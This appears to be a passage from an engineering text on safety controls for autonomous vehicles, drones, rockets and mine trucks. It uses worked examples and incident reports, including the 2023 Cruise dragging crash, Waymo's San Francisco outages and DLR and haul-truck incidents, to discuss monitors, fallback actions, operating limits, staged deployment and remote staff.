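A behaviour guard can let a fatal error through. If the network leaves a person off the list and the planner requests a straight path at 10 m/s, the speed and steering are both within limits. The guard may also not react to abrupt changes in a network's output that stay inside the envelope. Only a guard with independent information about what is on the track can detect the omission. The squat switches on Amazon's older drone provided this kind of independent information about landings.

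Engineers can make a monitor more sensitive, but then it raises more false alarms, and on a public road each false alarm creates a hazard of its own. Suppose one unnecessary stop in a thousand leads to a collision from behind. The table compares two invented settings of the same monitor:

| Setting | Dangerous errors caught | False stops | Collisions per hour from missed errors | Collisions per hour from false stops | Total |
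|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive | 90% | 1 in 1,000 hours | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| More sensitive | 99% | 1 in 50 hours | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The more sensitive setting catches more errors but causes nearly twice as many collisions. On a closed track with no traffic behind the vehicle, false stops would only waste time, and that setting would be much better. An engineer therefore can't choose the threshold from the monitor's test results alone.

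### When stopping is dangerous

Bloomfield and colleagues list several recovery actions. The machine can correct its course, continue at reduced speed, halt temporarily, or abort by returning to its starting point or entering a safe state that it can't leave by itself. For a vehicle that has lost all its sensors, they suggest an "eyes closed" strategy of slowing down and stopping without colliding with anything. At the supply vehicle's top speed, this works only if the 15 metres ahead were clear when the sensors failed. The ground on both sides must have been clear too, since a person can walk almost 4 metres while the vehicle stops.

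Stopping is a reasonable default for a slow vehicle on its own track, but it can be the worst choice on a rail crossing. Suppose a guard detects glare and stops the supply vehicle just as it drives onto the rails, with a train 200 metres away at 25 m/s (90 km/h). If the train brakes at 1 m/s², it needs more than 300 metres to stop and hits the vehicle at 15 m/s. Had the 4-metre vehicle continued at 5 m/s, it would have cleared a 10-metre crossing in under 3 seconds.

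The fallback action therefore has to depend on where the vehicle is. Before the rails, the vehicle should stop unless it has room to clear them completely. Once on the rails, it should keep moving unless something blocks the way. This makes the recovery function more complicated, because it needs a reliable position estimate. An error in that estimate could make the vehicle stop on the rails or drive on when it should have waited. If the motors fail on the crossing, no fallback action inside the vehicle will help.

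An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, and even a drone that can hover must land before its battery runs out. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an inspection drone for underground mines, where satellite navigation doesn't work and the drone may lose its signal. Its fallback is to retrace its path and land. This makes sense because the drone has just flown that way safely, but the hazard analysis still had to cover collisions with the mine's structures and, at worst, a fire or an explosion. The drone also needs enough battery to get back. If a battery lasts 20 minutes and engineers keep 2 in reserve, a drone that flies home at the same speed must turn back within 9 minutes.

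Engineers who test uncrewed aircraft on military ranges sometimes choose a deliberate crash as the fallback action. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which US test ranges share, requires that terminating the flight of a remotely piloted aircraft leave it unstable and unable to glide. The aircraft then falls inside an area that the range has cleared of people, whereas the same action over a suburb would endanger residents.

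The car industry usually uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that a fallback action should reach. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term is misleading, because it means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, but not necessarily to an objective minimum. The San Francisco crash that Koopman analyses shows that trying to reach this condition can cause serious harm.

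### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, one of its cars was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. The taxi was empty, and no remote operator was watching it continuously. After the light turned green, a woman started to cross the road on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the taxi's lane but had to stop in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. Koopman's timeline, measured from the moment the taxi hit her, continues as follows:

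| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −5.3 s | The woman leaves the taxi's lane. The taxi is at 13.5 mph (22 km/h) and accelerating. |
| −4.7 s | She stops in front of the Nissan. |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) without braking. |
| −0.78 s | The impact has thrown her into the taxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it. |
| −0.25 s | The taxi's software sends braking and steering commands at 19.1 mph (31 km/h). |
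| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and a front wheel then runs over her. |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops with her underneath. |
| 1.83 s | The taxi starts to pull over. |
| 5.8 s | The software registers wheel slip and begins to slow the taxi. |
| 8.8 s | The taxi stops for good. |

While pulling over, the taxi dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with severe injuries.

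Exponent, an engineering consultancy that investigated the crash, identified three errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and had the car's own position wrong. It registered a side collision, after which it was designed to pull over and clear the road. Fox Business reported that it also failed to register that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb, so the manoeuvre had little purpose. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so the errors were insufficiencies in the terms of ISO 21448.

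A simple check worked better than the complex perception system at two points. Just before the impact, the software no longer consistently classified or tracked the woman as a pedestrian, and the taxi braked only because it detected something in the road ahead. After the impact, her legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, but the software never classified them. A check for wheel slip, which needed no camera, ended the dragging. Without it, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres). Both results support using monitors that don't have to recognise what they detect.

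The obstacle check came too late to prevent the collision. The software sent the braking command 0.53 seconds after the woman entered the lane, and the taxi covered about 4.5 of the 6.6 metres in that time. According to Exponent's analysis, braking at once would have avoided her. The software had also accelerated towards her while she was still crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time the taxi arrived. It then predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but didn't account for the possibility that they would hit each other. A driver who expected that accident could have slowed down almost five seconds before the taxi hit her.

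The fallback action was the more serious failure. The taxi stopped, then moved again a twentieth of a second later, although its software had just detected a collision and lost track of a pedestrian. Staff at a remote centre in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already pulling over. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote help and should not move until its software has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone under the car. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a related safeguard in 2021, a world model that keeps track of people after they disappear from view.

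Koopman suggests that criticism of Cruise's stranded taxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to automate the manoeuvre. That pressure was reasonable in ordinary cases, since a stationary car endangers the traffic behind it. But collisions are rare, so waiting for a minute after each one would block very little traffic, while moving with someone under the car can kill that person. A simple monitor could easily enforce this rule if it detects the collision, without knowing which side of the car was hit.

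Koopman reports that after the crash, Cruise's staff argued that it was impractical to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such an impact, using terms such as "insane hypothetical". According to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, published by Cruise (2024), this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles. That record provides little evidence about a fallback action that cars had rarely, if ever, carried out with a person underneath.

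Cruise's conduct after the crash did most of the damage to its business. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed government officials the next day, according to Cruise's report. In most of those briefings, staff tried to play a video of the whole crash but did not mention the dragging aloud. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead, but the firm interviewed no regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The company then recalled 950 vehicles, its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24% of its workforce.

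### Rockets that end their own flight

Rocket engineers have had more success replacing a human safety officer with a monitor. Traditionally, an officer on the ground watched tracking data and sent a radio command to destroy a rocket that strayed towards people. Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* reports that the officer had about 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide, excluding the time to send the command, and could destroy a rocket unnecessarily.

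*Autonomous Flight Safety System (AFSS)* (Simpson, Bull and Zoerner, 2007) describes a NASA project to move this decision on board the rocket. Redundant processors read the rocket's position and motion from satellite navigation and inertial sensors, then apply fixed rules that the launch range's safety authorities set for the mission. A rule might be to end the flight if the rocket crosses a line on the map. Mobility Engineering Technology reported that rockets launching from US federal ranges would have to carry such a system from 2025.

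The Range Commanders Council sets strict requirements for flight termination systems, whether a person or a computer gives the command:

- **Reliability:** at least 0.999, with 95% confidence.
- **Redundancy:** no single failure may stop the system from working. Each of the two redundant halves has its own power source, cables and connectors, and engineers mount them as far apart as possible, for instance on opposite sides of the rocket.
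- **Independence:** a failure elsewhere in the rocket must not disable the system.
- **Survival:** the system must still work if the rocket flies off course or starts to break up. In an autonomous system, this includes the tracking equipment.

The two halves may still share a passive part, such as an antenna, and small vehicles may not have room for full separation.

Showing a reliability of 0.999 with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. Redundancy reduces that number. If each half of a redundant system fails in at most 3% of uses and the halves fail independently, both fail in at most 0.03², or 0.09%, of uses. Engineers can show the 3% figure with about 100 failure-free trials of one half. The calculation depends on independence, which is why the standard requires separate cables and mountings. The council considers the reliability requirement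 met without 3,000 trials if the developer complies with the standard's rules for design, component tests and checks before flight.

Certification also requires safety staff at every range where the rocket will fly to approve the system. A range that did not help adapt the requirements to that rocket can restore the original ones. For commercial launches, the US Federal Aviation Administration has separate rules for "highly reliable" and "reduced reliability" systems. According to guidance in the Federal Register (2025), no credible fault should increase the risk to the public above that of normal operation, even with a reduced-reliability system. Developers must document how they comply, with design and test details for each component.

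The rocket's monitor is easier to bound than road perception because it meets both feasibility conditions almost fully. The envelope is a set of lines that people draw before launch, and the monitor detects violations by comparing a few measurements with them. A tester can simulate a rocket just inside a line and just outside it, and know in each case whether the monitor should report a violation. In road perception, nobody can write down such a line between images that contain a pedestrian and images that don't.

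A flight termination system can also be less reliable than the supply vehicle's system for detecting people. It is allowed to fail once in 1,000 uses, and it is needed only when a rocket has already gone wrong. If one rocket in 20 strayed, the system would fail to stop a stray rocket once in 20,000 launches. The supply vehicle has to detect people on most of its journeys, so the same failure rate would cause a collision within weeks or months.

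A false alarm destroys an uncrewed rocket but need not hurt anyone, because the range keeps people away from where debris could fall. Safety staff can therefore set the limits cautiously. The rules or the navigation data can still be wrong, and redundant processors would all make the same mistake if they received the same false position.

Engineers could fit the supply vehicle with a similar monitor, which would stop it if it strayed more than a metre from its route. They could test the monitor thoroughly and give it separate wiring and power. The monitor would keep the vehicle from driving into a building beside the track, but it would not detect a person standing on the track.

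## Limits on where, when and near whom the machine runs

Keeping people out of a rocket's debris area is an operational control, but it works without anyone watching the rocket. Other machines can have similar limits if people choose the route, build a fence or set a speed limit before the run.

| Limit | Hazards it reduces | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Functional hazards in conditions the machine handles badly | Knowing those conditions and noticing when they arise |
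| Separation from people | Collisions from any cause, and physical hazards such as fire | A barrier, and control over everyone who passes it |
| Cap on energy | The severity of collisions from any cause | A limit that the driving software can't override |
| Limited first deployment | Harm from hazards that nobody has found yet | Evidence that still applies at the next stage |

### Routes, weather and light

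The supply vehicle's operating domain might be the 2 km track between its two sites, at up to 10 m/s on dry ground and 5 m/s on wet grass, with the sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend defining the environment strictly and reviewing the definition before each mission. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) adds a check that the machine is in a safe state before it performs any task.

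A check at departure protects the whole trip only if conditions stay suitable throughout. The supply vehicle needs 200 seconds to cover 2 km at top speed, so checking the sky before it leaves is usually enough. Plans for an uncrewed ship's three-day crossing have to allow for changes in the weather.

The rule about the sun needs only a clock and an almanac. At London's latitude, it would let the vehicle run for about 14 hours a day in midsummer but only about four in midwinter. A light sensor would allow more running time, because low sun causes no glare behind thick cloud, but the vehicle would then depend on the sensor to detect glare. An almanac can't be used to predict glare from midday sun reflecting off a wet road.

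### Leaving the operating domain

McDermid and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an autonomous system always stays within its intended domain. The machine therefore has to detect when it has left that domain or is about to leave it, and then respond safely, but either function can fail.

In April 2026, a Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio even though it had detected water that it might not be able to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo added operating restrictions the same day. It suspended service in San Antonio and limited access to faster roads where flash floods might occur, Transport Topics (2026) reported. The company also tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent software fix, according to The Next Web (2026). These restrictions are quick to introduce because a car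 needs only a map and a weather warning to follow them, but they won't help if a road floods without warning.

Road conditions in mines can be hard to detect. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, reviewed 53 official summaries of incidents with autonomous haul trucks in Western Australia. In ten of them, a truck lost traction on a wet road. One truck was driving down a ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels slid, and it came to rest against an earth bank. The initial investigation suggested that the mine had put too much water on the ramp, a hazard that a limit based on rainfall would have missed.

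The truck had operated as designed, so this was an insufficiency and not a malfunction. Controllers can't see the road surface directly and rely on people in the mine to report its condition. If nobody does, the trucks keep driving at a speed that is safe only on a dry road.

### Driverless metros

Driverless metros are the strongest evidence that functional hazards need not be hard to control without an operator. McDermid and colleagues mention the good safety record of London's Docklands Light Railway (DLR) but give no accident figures. On the DLR, barriers and signalling perform most of the safety functions that a road vehicle would need its perception system to perform.

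Signalling lets a train move forward only as far as the track ahead is free of other trains. The rails steer the train, so the main thing left to control is how far it may go before it stops. Engineers can write and test a complete rule for that, but not for recognising a pedestrian. Stopping is also usually safe, because the signalling holds back the next train.

A driver adds less protection on a railway than on a road. A train that brakes at 1 m/s² from 20 m/s (72 km/h) needs 200 metres to stop. If a driver saw someone on the track 50 metres ahead and braked at once, the train would still hit that person at about 17 m/s. A railway has to keep people off the track even when trains have drivers, so removing the driver takes away a fairly weak control.

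The separation can still fail. *Report 16/2009* (2009), from the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes one case. At 05:22 on 4 April 2008, near Deptford Bridge, the first Docklands Light Railway train of the day from Lewisham hit a steel drilling jig that engineering workers had used earlier that morning. The train was driving itself with 59 people on board. One axle derailed, and the train stopped 88 metres past the jig, but nobody was hurt. The barriers kept the public out, but the workers had to be on the track, and the signalling that keeps trains apart did not protect against a tool on the track. RAIB recommended that the contractor review the role of the person in charge of the works and keep its written methods up to date.

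Separation also ends at the platform, where passengers have to come within reach of the train. RAIB's *Dangerous train door incident at Bank station* describes how DLR doors trapped a passenger's coat in 2017. DLR trains have no driver but do carry staff, and a member of staff on board was responsible for the train's departure. Defects in the camera system hid the door that had trapped the coat. Among other things, RAIB recommended reviewing the rubber door edges so that people could pull trapped objects out with less force, which would help whether or not anyone was watching.

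The metros show that an operational control can be very effective without an operator, as long as someone controls the surroundings. A transport company could fence the supply vehicle's track but not the public road it crosses, and no one can fence the area where a surveillance drone flies.

### Haul trucks and the vehicles around them

Mines can keep the public out, but crewed water carts, graders and service vehicles have to use the same roads as the autonomous haul trucks. Much of the separation is therefore virtual. The control system assigns each truck a path. Crewed vehicles transmit their positions and carry a screen that shows the trucks' planned paths. If a crewed vehicle enters a truck's path, the truck brakes.

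Burgess-Limerick and colleagues count 1,070 autonomous haul trucks worldwide in 2022, about two-thirds of them in Australia. By July 2026, one Chinese company, CiDi, had more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines, according to *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (Nordqvist, 2026).

Driverless mine trucks have a good safety record, but it is hard to summarise in one figure. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, compared trucks at one Western Australian mine over five financial years. Driverless trucks averaged 866 incidents per million hours, about 11% fewer than the 968 for manually driven trucks. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the same study for a fall of more than 90% in the overall incident rate at BHP's Jimblebar mine, over four years in which the mine introduced driverless trucks. Other improvements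 at the mine may have contributed to that fall, since it compares the site with its own past rather than driverless trucks with manual ones.

The mining company Rio Tinto reports a roughly tenfold difference in near-collisions between its autonomous and manual sites. Together, these figures make it likely that driverless trucks collide less often, but they are weaker evidence that the trucks have far fewer incidents of every kind. Pascoe and colleagues also found that the most common hazard was driver awareness for manual trucks but road conditions for driverless ones.

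Removing the driver reduced exposure to some physical hazards. In 2018, lightning struck an unoccupied autonomous truck and a tyre exploded, damaging the cab.

The most common incidents in the 53 summaries happened where the separation broke down. In 18 of them, a crewed vehicle entered an autonomous truck's path, and seven of those ended in a collision. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from the state regulator WorkSafe WA, describes one collision, on a night shift in August 2014. A controller told an autonomous truck to turn right at a junction and loop round to an excavator. The junction existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart did not know the truck would turn, and tried to swerve when it did. The truck detected the cart but, at about 40 km/h, could not stop in time. The cart driver had minor injuries.

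WorkSafe WA blamed the truck's speed and response time, and poor management of changes to the road layout. The cart had a screen that could show the truck's path, but its driver was not fully aware of that path. Keeping vehicles apart in this way, without an operator watching the truck, depends on every nearby driver knowing what the truck will do. Drivers can also come to rely on the truck too much. In another incident, a light vehicle drove through a junction without stopping, less than 10 metres in front of an autonomous truck, possibly because its driver trusted the truck to brake. The truck might not have been able to brake in time on a wet road.

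### Stopped trucks that start again

A stationary truck can be more dangerous than a moving one if people think it is safe to approach. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes a near miss in which a communications trailer failed and two autonomous trucks stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact with the control system. Staff believed the trucks themselves had lost contact, and the mine sent two workers to drive them away manually.

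The system kept a virtual safety zone around each of those vehicles. As the workers were about to board, someone deactivated the last vehicle, and its zone disappeared. Nothing now blocked the trucks, so they sounded their horns twice and drove off. Each part of the system had worked as designed. One worker got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

The trucks had lights that showed they were only paused, but the workers did not notice the lights. WorkSafe WA recommended defining the states in which people can safely approach a truck and making those states recognisable on site. Under the Department of Defense guide's stricter rule, people should consider an unmanned system unsafe until they can verify that it is safe. A technician could apply this rule to the supply vehicle by removing a key, which physically disconnects the motors and so also protects against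 a software error.

### Limits on energy

Keeping people away from a machine reduces the number it can hit, and capping its energy reduces the harm to anyone it does hit. Halving the supply vehicle's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, whatever made it fail to brake, while halving its mass would only halve the energy.

The US Federal Aviation Administration uses energy in its rules for flying small drones over people. In one category, an impact must cause less severe injury than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (15 joules). Another category allows up to 25 foot-pounds (34 joules), but its drones may not fly over open-air gatherings. Neither category allows exposed rotating parts that could cut skin, which is a separate physical hazard. The table shows how fast different machines could move if their kinetic energy had to stay within these figures:

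| Machine | Mass | Speed at 15 J | Speed at 34 J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | 0.25 kg | 11 m/s | 16 m/s |
| Larger drone | 1 kg | 5.5 m/s | 8.2 m/s |
| Supply vehicle | 2,000 kg | 0.12 m/s | 0.18 m/s |
| Empty haul truck | 200,000 kg | 0.012 m/s | 0.018 m/s |

A speed cap this strict is practical only for light machines. At 0.12 m/s, the supply vehicle would take more than four and a half hours to cover its 2 km track. Haul trucks would be dangerous at any useful speed, so sites have to keep them apart from people.

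Limiting kinetic energy also doesn't prevent every injury a slow machine can cause. A vehicle that touches someone at 0.12 m/s and keeps pushing can crush them against a wall, because its motors keep supplying energy. Engineers would have to limit the pushing force as well.

The speed cap protects against software errors only if the software can't change it. If the planner both chooses the speed and enforces the limit, one error can make it choose too high a speed and fail to enforce the limit. A separate limiter in the motor controller is better, but it can't stop the vehicle from rolling downhill if the brakes fail. A drop of 5 metres adds about 98,000 joules, nearly as much as the vehicle has at top speed, so keeping the route flat also limits the vehicle's energy.

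A robot's surroundings can limit the harm it does. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) presents a safety case for a hypothetical robot that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel. Anderson and Dennis estimate that a collision would expose someone to less than 2 millisieverts of radiation, less than the average person in the UK receives in a year. Because the harm is limited, a simple guard is enough. Whiskers around the robot cut the power to its propellers when they touch something, and the safety case doesn't have to rely on the neural network that classifies images. Anderson and Dennis conclude that autonomy alone doesn't always call for new safety measures. Their argument is convincing for a pond with known walls, though the robot has no operating record to support it.

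### Limited first deployment

Engineers can apply all these limits strictly at first and relax them as evidence grows. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest this in at least seven entries of their tables of doubts and remedies. They recommend limited use when nobody can find a feasible control, when the likelihood of machine-learning failures is hard to quantify, and when a change is too complex to specify fully.

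Pandey and colleagues propose three stages for their automated depot. Vans first drive below 10 mph with people kept out, then at 10–25 mph with people still kept out, and finally at the higher speed with people free to enter. Their safety ratings change as follows:

| Safety goal | Slow, people kept out | Fast, people kept out | Fast, people free to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van detects obstacles | QM | QM | B |
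| Brakes work | QM | QM | B |
| Speed and acceleration stay limited | A | A | C |
| Radio link works | QM | QM | A |
| Building detects obstacles | QM | A | C |
| Emergency stop is available | QM | A | C |

A higher speed raises two goals by one level, while letting people in raises all six by one or two. By these ratings, keeping people out matters more than driving slowly.

But a stage that keeps people out provides little evidence about how well the machine detects them. The supply vehicle could drive 300,000 hours on an empty track and never encounter a pedestrian. If it drove at 2 m/s among trained staff, it would encounter people often, with only 4,000 joules of kinetic energy and a stopping distance of less than half a metre once the brakes acted. Even at that speed, a two-tonne vehicle could badly injure someone who fell under a wheel, so engineers would probably start with dummies.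 The depot analysis leaves out a stage that combines low speed with free access, though it might be the most informative stage before the last one.

A more general objection is that each widening weakens the earlier evidence, because results from old conditions may not apply to new ones. The effect can be large even if the change is small. Suppose the supply vehicles have driven 300,000 failure-free hours in dry weather, which gives a bound of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Their owner then lets them run in rain, which makes up a tenth of their hours. After 3,000 failure-free hours in rain, the bound for rain is 10⁻³, and the bound for the whole operation is:

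0.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.1 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

That is 11 times weaker than before, although nine-tenths of the driving hasn't changed. The confidence also drops from 95% to at least 90%, because either bound could be wrong. To bring the total down to 2 × 10⁻⁵, the vehicles would need about 27,000 failure-free hours in rain.

The objection is therefore correct, but staged deployment is still useful. Evidence gathered in dry weather still applies to those conditions, and engineers know which other conditions need more testing. Staged deployment works best if they change one condition at a time. A company that introduces a new city, faster roads and a new software version in the same week can't easily tell which change caused a new kind of failure.

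A long rollout doesn't guarantee that the last stage is safe. In July 2025, BHP announced that 33 autonomous trucks were fully operating at part of its Escondida copper mine in Chile after a five-year rollout, according to Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues in *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*. In late August, an autonomous truck hit a mechanical shovel. The mine's union said another had overturned the week before, but BHP dated one of the incidents to March. The union reported no injuries, and BHP said nobody had been exposed in the shovel collision.

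Stages can also be reversed. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026. Three cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic. Waymo recalled its fleet days later and said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem. A car can comply with the ban even if it can't reliably recognise a closed lane, because it only has to identify which road it is on.

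## Remote staff, fleet-wide stops and updates

After a company's machines leave the depot, remote staff can deal with them one at a time, and engineers can suspend or update the whole fleet. Both do part of an operator's job, but they usually act more slowly than an operator at the controls.

### Driving, monitoring and assisting from a distance

The term "remote operator" covers at least three jobs. A remote driver steers and brakes a machine over a radio link. A remote monitor watches one or more machines and steps in when something looks wrong. A remote assistant answers questions that the machine sends while it keeps driving itself. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that robotaxi companies use remote access to varying degrees, and that Waymo's "fleet response" agents answer questions the car sends.

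Suppose a person steps onto the track while the supply vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s. The times below are assumptions, and the distances include 10 metres of braking:

| Remote worker | What takes time | Time until the brakes act | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Video delay, reaction, return signal | 1.5 s | 25 m |
| Monitor already watching this vehicle | Noticing that it isn't braking, deciding, sending a stop command | 3 s | 40 m |
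| Assistant | Connecting, reading the question, answering | 10 s | 110 m |

All three are too late if the person is 15 metres ahead. Staff connected to the Cruise taxi within five seconds of its collision, but the supply vehicle would travel 50 metres in that time. A person monitoring several vehicles is slower still. Someone who looks at ten screens for two seconds each leaves each vehicle unwatched for 18 seconds at a time, long enough for it to travel 180 metres.

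Assistance also depends on the machine detecting that it needs help. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026), a reprinted *New York Times* report, quotes Koopman as saying that the technology "struggles to know when it's in a novel situation". It also describes a Waymo that drove through a closed highway lane in May 2026. A passenger pressed the support button, but nobody answered until the car had left the highway by itself.

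Remote staff can therefore prevent harm mainly from hazards that take minutes to develop. They can keep the supply vehicle in its shed after a flood warning, or send it around a fire. After a collision they can only limit the harm, by calling an ambulance, telling rescuers about the battery and keeping the vehicle from moving again. They may not have enough time to help even when the vehicle is stationary. If it has stopped on a rail crossing, a train 200 metres away travelling at 25 m/s will reach it in eight seconds unless the train brakes, which is too soon for an assistant who needs ten seconds to answer.

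Ships often give remote staff more time to act. Two vessels 2 km apart and closing at 10 m/s have 200 seconds before they meet. Even so, according to Rajabally and Wylie in *Maritime Autonomy and Safety at Sea*, the American Bureau of Shipping assumes in its guidance that risk rises when supervision is remote instead of on board, and rises further when it is periodic or on demand instead of continuous.

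### Vehicles per remote worker

Waymo had 70 remote staff for about 3,000 vehicles in March 2026, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), which covers a hearing before San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. That is about 43 vehicles per person if all 70 work at the same time, and more if they work in shifts. The ratio on duty is uncertain, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says company representatives at the hearing declined to disclose the ratio of remote staff to fleet size. By August the fleet had grown to nearly 4,000 vehicles.

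Some of the staff work in the Philippines, which one supervisor found hard to justify in an emergency. Waymo replied that their location had no effect on the events under discussion. This is plausible as far as signal delay is concerned. Manila is about 11,200 km from San Francisco, and light in an optical fibre makes the round trip in about 0.11 seconds. Real networks add more delay, but the total would still be small compared with the time a person needs to read and answer a question. Delay would matter much more if the staff drove the cars remotely, and local knowledge might matter even when they only assist.

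Many questions arriving at once is a bigger problem. Suppose each of 3,000 cars asks one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, 25 staff would be busy. If the cars ask independently, the number of busy staff has a standard deviation of about 5, so 70 staff would almost never all be busy at once. By this calculation, the company has far more staff than it needs.

### The San Francisco power cut

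On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that cellular networks failed too.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff that it was safe to go, a precaution from the early days of the service. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the cars stood still while they waited.

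More than 1,500 cars stopped for at least two minutes, according to KQED. The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 "stoppages", so the number of separate cars may be smaller. With the invented figures above, 70 staff can answer 140 questions a minute. If 1,500 questions arrive together, the last car waits almost 11 minutes, even if no other car in the country needs help.

The backlog also delayed people trying to get the cars moved. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. SFCTA reports that they delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

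Waymo suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. Its roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars by the company's count, and first responders had to move two.

No single car did anything very dangerous. A car that stops and requests help when it is unsure is following a sensible rule, and on an ordinary day the answer comes quickly. But the dark signals caused many cars to request help at once, which left too few staff to answer. An analyst who multiplied the chance that a car needs help by the usual chance that nobody is free would have greatly underestimated the risk, just as the fault tree does when low sun blinds both the camera and the operator.

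Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might need to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

The event was foreseeable. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) described an earlier mass stranding after a concert overloaded the phone network. They asked what would happen if an earthquake or similar disaster cut communications or power to traffic signals.

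Waymo responded with a fleet-wide update that gives cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents. The update should reduce questions to staff, but it removes some human checks. Whether that is safer depends on how often staff correctly answered "no" before the update, which Waymo hasn't published.

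### Wuhan and the Fourth of July

A fleet can also stop because of a failure in the company's own systems. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, according to The Express Tribune (2026), and the police blamed a "system failure". Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports minor collisions and passengers stranded on an expressway, but no injuries. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes some passengers waiting for hours. Stopping may be a reasonable fallback for one faulty car, but when a hundred cars stop together on an expressway, each becomes an obstacle.

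San Francisco had another stoppage on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people gathered on the waterfront for fireworks. The Star reports that Waymo had prepared this time by sending an employee to the city's emergency centre, restricting where people could order cars, and having a team that could take manual control of stuck ones. Cars still stalled more than two hours before the show, and some drivers were stuck behind them for over three hours.

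Several of the Waymos ran out of battery, and more remote staff would not have helped those cars. The crowd that had stopped them also kept tow trucks from getting through the traffic.

KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that the mayor wants companies to have to prove they are ready for large crowds before they deploy. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported other big events, including World Cup matches. Both may be right, since a fleet can handle several large events and still be overloaded by a later one.

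### Suspending part of a service

A suspension works without anyone understanding the fault. Engineers need to know only where or when the machines get into trouble.

Waymo's freeway problems show that a suspension can be more reliable than a repair. After the construction-zone incidents of May 2026, the company took its cars off freeways, worked on a fix and returned in late July. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles pointed out that the November incidents near Burlingame had happened despite the earlier restrictions and corrective action. The department's freeway ban took effect on 11 November and lasts until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem.

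Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets. Its next recall also covered junctions where police or city workers direct traffic by hand, as Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*. "Recall" is a legal term here, and the cars stay in service and receive new software.

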